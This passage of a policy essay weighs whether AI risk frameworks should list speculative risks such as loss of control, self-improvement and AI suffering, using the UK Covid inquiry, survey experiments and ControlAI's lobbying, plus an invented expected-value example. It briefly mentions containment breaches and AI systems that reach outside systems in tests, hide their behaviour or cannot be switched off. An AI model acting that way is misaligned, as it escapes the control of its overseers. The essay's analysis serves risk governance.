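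The report also contains evidence for part of Dai's argument, because progress on the visible risk had made people overconfident. In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad believed the country was among the best prepared for a pandemic. The Welsh government's risk scores suggested it had become better at limiting the impact of one. The government's most senior civil servant told the inquiry that the entries had been too general and "probably gave some inappropriate assurance".

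But listing a risk did not guarantee preparation. Influenza had been at the top of the national list since 2005, and Britain was still ill prepared for a catastrophic emergency. In its 2018–19 risk register, Northern Ireland's health department warned that inadequate planning might leave the health sector unable to respond to an emergency. The department did too little about this, and the inquiry heard that the department lacked the resources.

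The comparison with AI has limits. A coronavirus pandemic was a fairly small step from earlier outbreaks. For containment, the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 could serve as the warning that SARS should have been for Covid-19. Runaway self-improvement and suffering in machines have no such precedent, so a drafter who leaves them out is not making the same mistake. The inquiry itself accepted that nobody could reasonably have expected full preparation for an unknown virus on this scale.

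This evidence also has a selection effect, because governments hold inquiries into disasters that happened, not into the many speculative risks that officials left out and that never materialised. Britain's experience shows that a narrow list can be very damaging, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

### The costs of listing

Hallett also warned of the opposite mistake, raising false alarms. Closer surveillance for new diseases produces more of them, and people who hear too many become cynical and trust the system less when a serious outbreak comes. A false alarm can do more damage than the outbreak would have. An entry in a risk list draws much less attention than a public alarm, although a headline about AI wiping out the human race can turn the entry into one.

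A group drafting guidelines also has limited time to discuss risks. In 2019, the European expert group argued at length over AGI, using time its members could have spent on the rest of the guidelines. The argument ended in a footnote, so the group got little of the benefit of listing the scenario despite the time it spent.

Critics usually make the broader claim that talk of existential risk distracts governments from harm AI is already doing. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it added that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks.

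*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds several weak premises in the claim that warnings about existential risk distract from present harms. In one version of the claim, the warnings create hype and investment, which then draw attention away from those harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the warnings. Even if the warnings did bring in money, that would not show that anyone neglected present harms as a result.

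Listing a risk can also lead to demands nobody can meet. If a framework requires a developer to show that its model could never suffer, or could never contribute to a loss of control decades later, no test result will be good enough. Careful and careless companies would then either all fail or all submit the same written reassurances. The House of Lords Library notes that high uncertainty about the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control makes it hard for policymakers to reduce the risk.

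The philosopher Huw Price still defends a low bar for taking risks seriously. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow this rule when they treat many patients as possible heart attack cases to avoid missing a real one. Price takes the rate for commercial flying, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from technology that could destroy humanity. On this principle, people need a much better case to set a catastrophic risk aside than to consider it.

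The obvious objection to a low bar for listing risks is "Pascal's mugging", in which somebody claims that an action could cause an enormous disaster, and anyone who multiplies probabilities by losses has to give in, however silly the claim. Price replies that people's estimates of the chance of AI disaster are far from tiny, and that in practice decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of those raising the concern. This reply works fairly well for loss of control, which leading AI scientists have warned about. But it makes listing a risk depend on respectability again, because the low bar then applies only to risks with eminent supporters. Suffering in AI systems had few such supporters when most of these lists were written.

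### Whether warnings lose their audience

The best experiments on distraction are in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). In three online studies with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, some people read five news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated various risks.

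The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not consistently drop. In the second study, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons. In the larger third study, the change was small, non-significant and in the other direction. Overall, participants in the third study thought AI more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

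This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, but much weaker evidence about official lists. Hoes and Gilardi measured how worried members of an online panel were after reading a few headlines. They did not test whether readers would trust an agency less if it published the warning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of related research, notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Committees have a fixed number of meetings, so discussing one risk can leave less time for another, even if survey participants can worry about one without worrying less about the other.

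Lawmakers are a more relevant audience. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, says it tells them about the risk of extinction "without mincing words". *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) states that the organisation briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in little over a year, and that the number of lawmakers briefed had reached 279 by March 2026. It also reports a coalition of more than 110 UK lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. The campaign probably could not have recruited so many if blunt warnings ruined a speaker's credibility.

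ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that support became easier to win after the first 40 to 50 supporters. Members of Parliament saw trusted colleagues involved, and some introduced the campaign to others. This suggests that the first people to take up a strange-sounding risk face a penalty, which shrinks as others join them. The later signatures are therefore weak evidence about the risk itself, because what was known about it need not have changed between the tenth supporter and the hundredth.

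All these figures come from an organisation that wants to show its method works. Lawmakers who accept a briefing are probably more receptive than those who decline, and signing a statement is easy. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares the recruitment with that of eight other British campaigns and recommends more funding, but it is written for people who already take the risk of extinction seriously. A campaign's skill at recruiting politicians also doesn't show whether a technical agency would keep its standing after saying the same thing.

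Support for legislation is a more demanding test. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence, but bills of this type very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. More than 10 MPs backed a 2026 amendment, on which ControlAI also advised, that would let the government order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. The coalition is much larger, but the two numbers are not directly comparable because it includes members of the House of Lords, who could not sponsor an amendment in the Commons.

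Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued in 2025 that people working on AI policy had been too timid. He urged them to say what they believe about the danger, because listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of a warning and respond accordingly. If he is right, advocates who expect to lose credibility cause some of that loss themselves. But he was about to publish a book making the blunt case, and people whose plain speaking was well received are more likely to recommend it than people who stopped being invited.

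This evidence suggests that by 2025 a politician or campaigner could warn of extinction from AI without losing much credibility. Famous scientists had given the same warning by then, so the loss may have been greater in 2019. Warning about AI suffering may still damage credibility a lot, and nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment or campaign on it.

### A worked example

Suppose drafters are considering a speculative risk, and every figure is invented. The risk has a 0.5% chance of occurring and would cause a loss of 1,000 units. If they list it, people will prepare, and preparation will reduce the expected loss by 5%. The benefit of listing it is

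0.005 × 1,000 × 0.05 = 0.25 units.

The other items on the list together avert 20 units of loss. Adding a strange item might make readers take the others less seriously, or leave staff less time for them. Listing it is worthwhile as long as it reduces their effect by less than 0.25 ÷ 20, or 1.25%.

| Probability of the risk | Expected loss | Averted by listing | Largest acceptable reduction in the other items' effect |
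|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 0.25 | 1.25% |
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.125% |

If a risk is ten times less likely, listing it justifies only a tenth as much damage to the list's credibility. Well-informed people can easily disagree by a factor of ten about the probability of something that has never happened, so two drafters with the same values might agree on how much listing a risk would hurt credibility and still disagree about whether to list it.

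The penalty is just as uncertain, and no existing study could measure one this small. In the third study by Hoes and Gilardi, the estimated change in the perceived impact of present harms has a standard error of about 0.15 points, judging by the effect and p-value they report. If people's average rating was 7 out of 10, a 1.25% reduction would be about 0.09 points, too small to detect reliably. Drafters can therefore only guess whether listing the risk would damage the document.

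If Dai's argument holds, omitting the risk does more harm. Suppose leaders release the system earlier when the risk is not on their list, and this raises the probability of disaster from 0.5% to 0.6%. The expected loss without listing is then 6 units. With listing it is 4.75 units, because preparation removes 5% of the original 5. Listing therefore prevents 1.25 units of expected loss, and it is worthwhile unless it reduces the effect of the other items by more than 6.25%. If the leaders would release the system on the same day regardless, this threshold goes back to 1.25%.

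The assumption that preparation removes 5% of the loss deserves as much scrutiny as the probability. When a department lists a risk but has no money to act on it, as in Northern Ireland, listing it has almost no benefit to offset any loss of credibility. The 5% figure also helps with Pascal's mugging. A 0.0005% chance of losing 1,000,000 units gives the same 0.25 units of benefit as the first row of the table, but only if preparation still removes 5% of the loss. It would probably remove less in a wild scenario that nobody understands, so the case for listing that scenario is much weaker even though the stakes are higher.

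### Ways to keep a risk in view

Drafters can put a speculative risk on a separate watch list instead of giving it a full entry or leaving it out. Somebody must monitor the risks on this list, but listing them brings no other duties. OpenAI's research categories come close to this. A watch list should lead to less preparation than a full entry, but its drawbacks should also be smaller.

In the invented example, suppose a full entry would reduce the effect of the other items by 2%, or 0.4 units. It would then do more harm than good, since its benefit is only 0.25 units. If a watch list removed 1% of the expected loss and reduced the other items' effect by 0.1%, it would gain 0.05 units and lose 0.02. But if the scenario's probability were 0.05%, the gain would be only 0.005 units, and even the watch list would not be worthwhile. A watch list therefore needs a standard for admission, or it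 will fill up with whichever disasters people happen to favour.

Dai's argument suggests that leaders may feel free to ignore a watch list when they decide on a release. A company could address this by requiring whoever approves a release to state in writing what the company knows about each item on the list. That would be a process rule in Casper's sense, because it wouldn't block the release.

Dai also suggested making leaders aware that there are probably important problems they can't see. Health planners already do this with "Disease X", a hypothetical future pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Hallett wants preparations to focus on the features that would make any pathogen dangerous, such as spreading before symptoms appear. An AI framework could include a similar entry for unknown routes to catastrophe, with preparations for features they might share, such as a system that hides its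 behaviour or that nobody can switch off.

An easier remedy is for drafters to publish a reason for each risk they considered and left out. Readers had to guess at the reasons behind NIST's individual decisions and the European footnote. Drafters could state that no test exists, that the law does not cover the harm, or that they thought the probability too low, and critics could then respond to that specific reason. Drafters who leave out a risk because it embarrasses them are unlikely to admit it and will give a more respectable reason. Even so, that reason would be on record, and others could check whether the drafters applied it to the rest of the list.

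Drafters could also say what would put an omitted risk back on the list. NIST left room for additions but set neither a condition nor a date for making them. Bommasani's group recommended agreeing in advance on how to respond to particular evidence, because people who disagree about whether the evidence will ever appear can still agree on what to do if it does. The condition has to be an early warning, not the disaster itself. For containment, it could be a model reaching outside systems during a test, which would have put the subject on the agenda after the breaches of 2026. A condition for AI suffering is harder to write because nobody knows what observation should count, so a fixed review date would work better. Hallett recommends reassessing Britain's emergency strategy at least every three years, whether or not anything has happened.

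Recorded dissent would help most where a text needs many signatures. The European group's rules let members either sign or dissent. A better rule would let them sign the document and add a short named statement on a disputed item. Metzinger could then have endorsed the rest of the guidelines while explaining why he wanted suffering included, and Dignum and Floridi could have explained why they did not. This would not satisfy a member who thinks any mention of the scenario discredits the whole text.

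Committees may also need someone whose job is to disagree. Hallett found that advisers had too little freedom to dissent and that "groupthink" often undermined their advice, and recommended regularly using outside "red teams" to challenge officials' assumptions. A red team of AI specialists would probably have noticed that the White House accord left out self-improvement, but might still have missed AI suffering unless it included someone who works on that subject.
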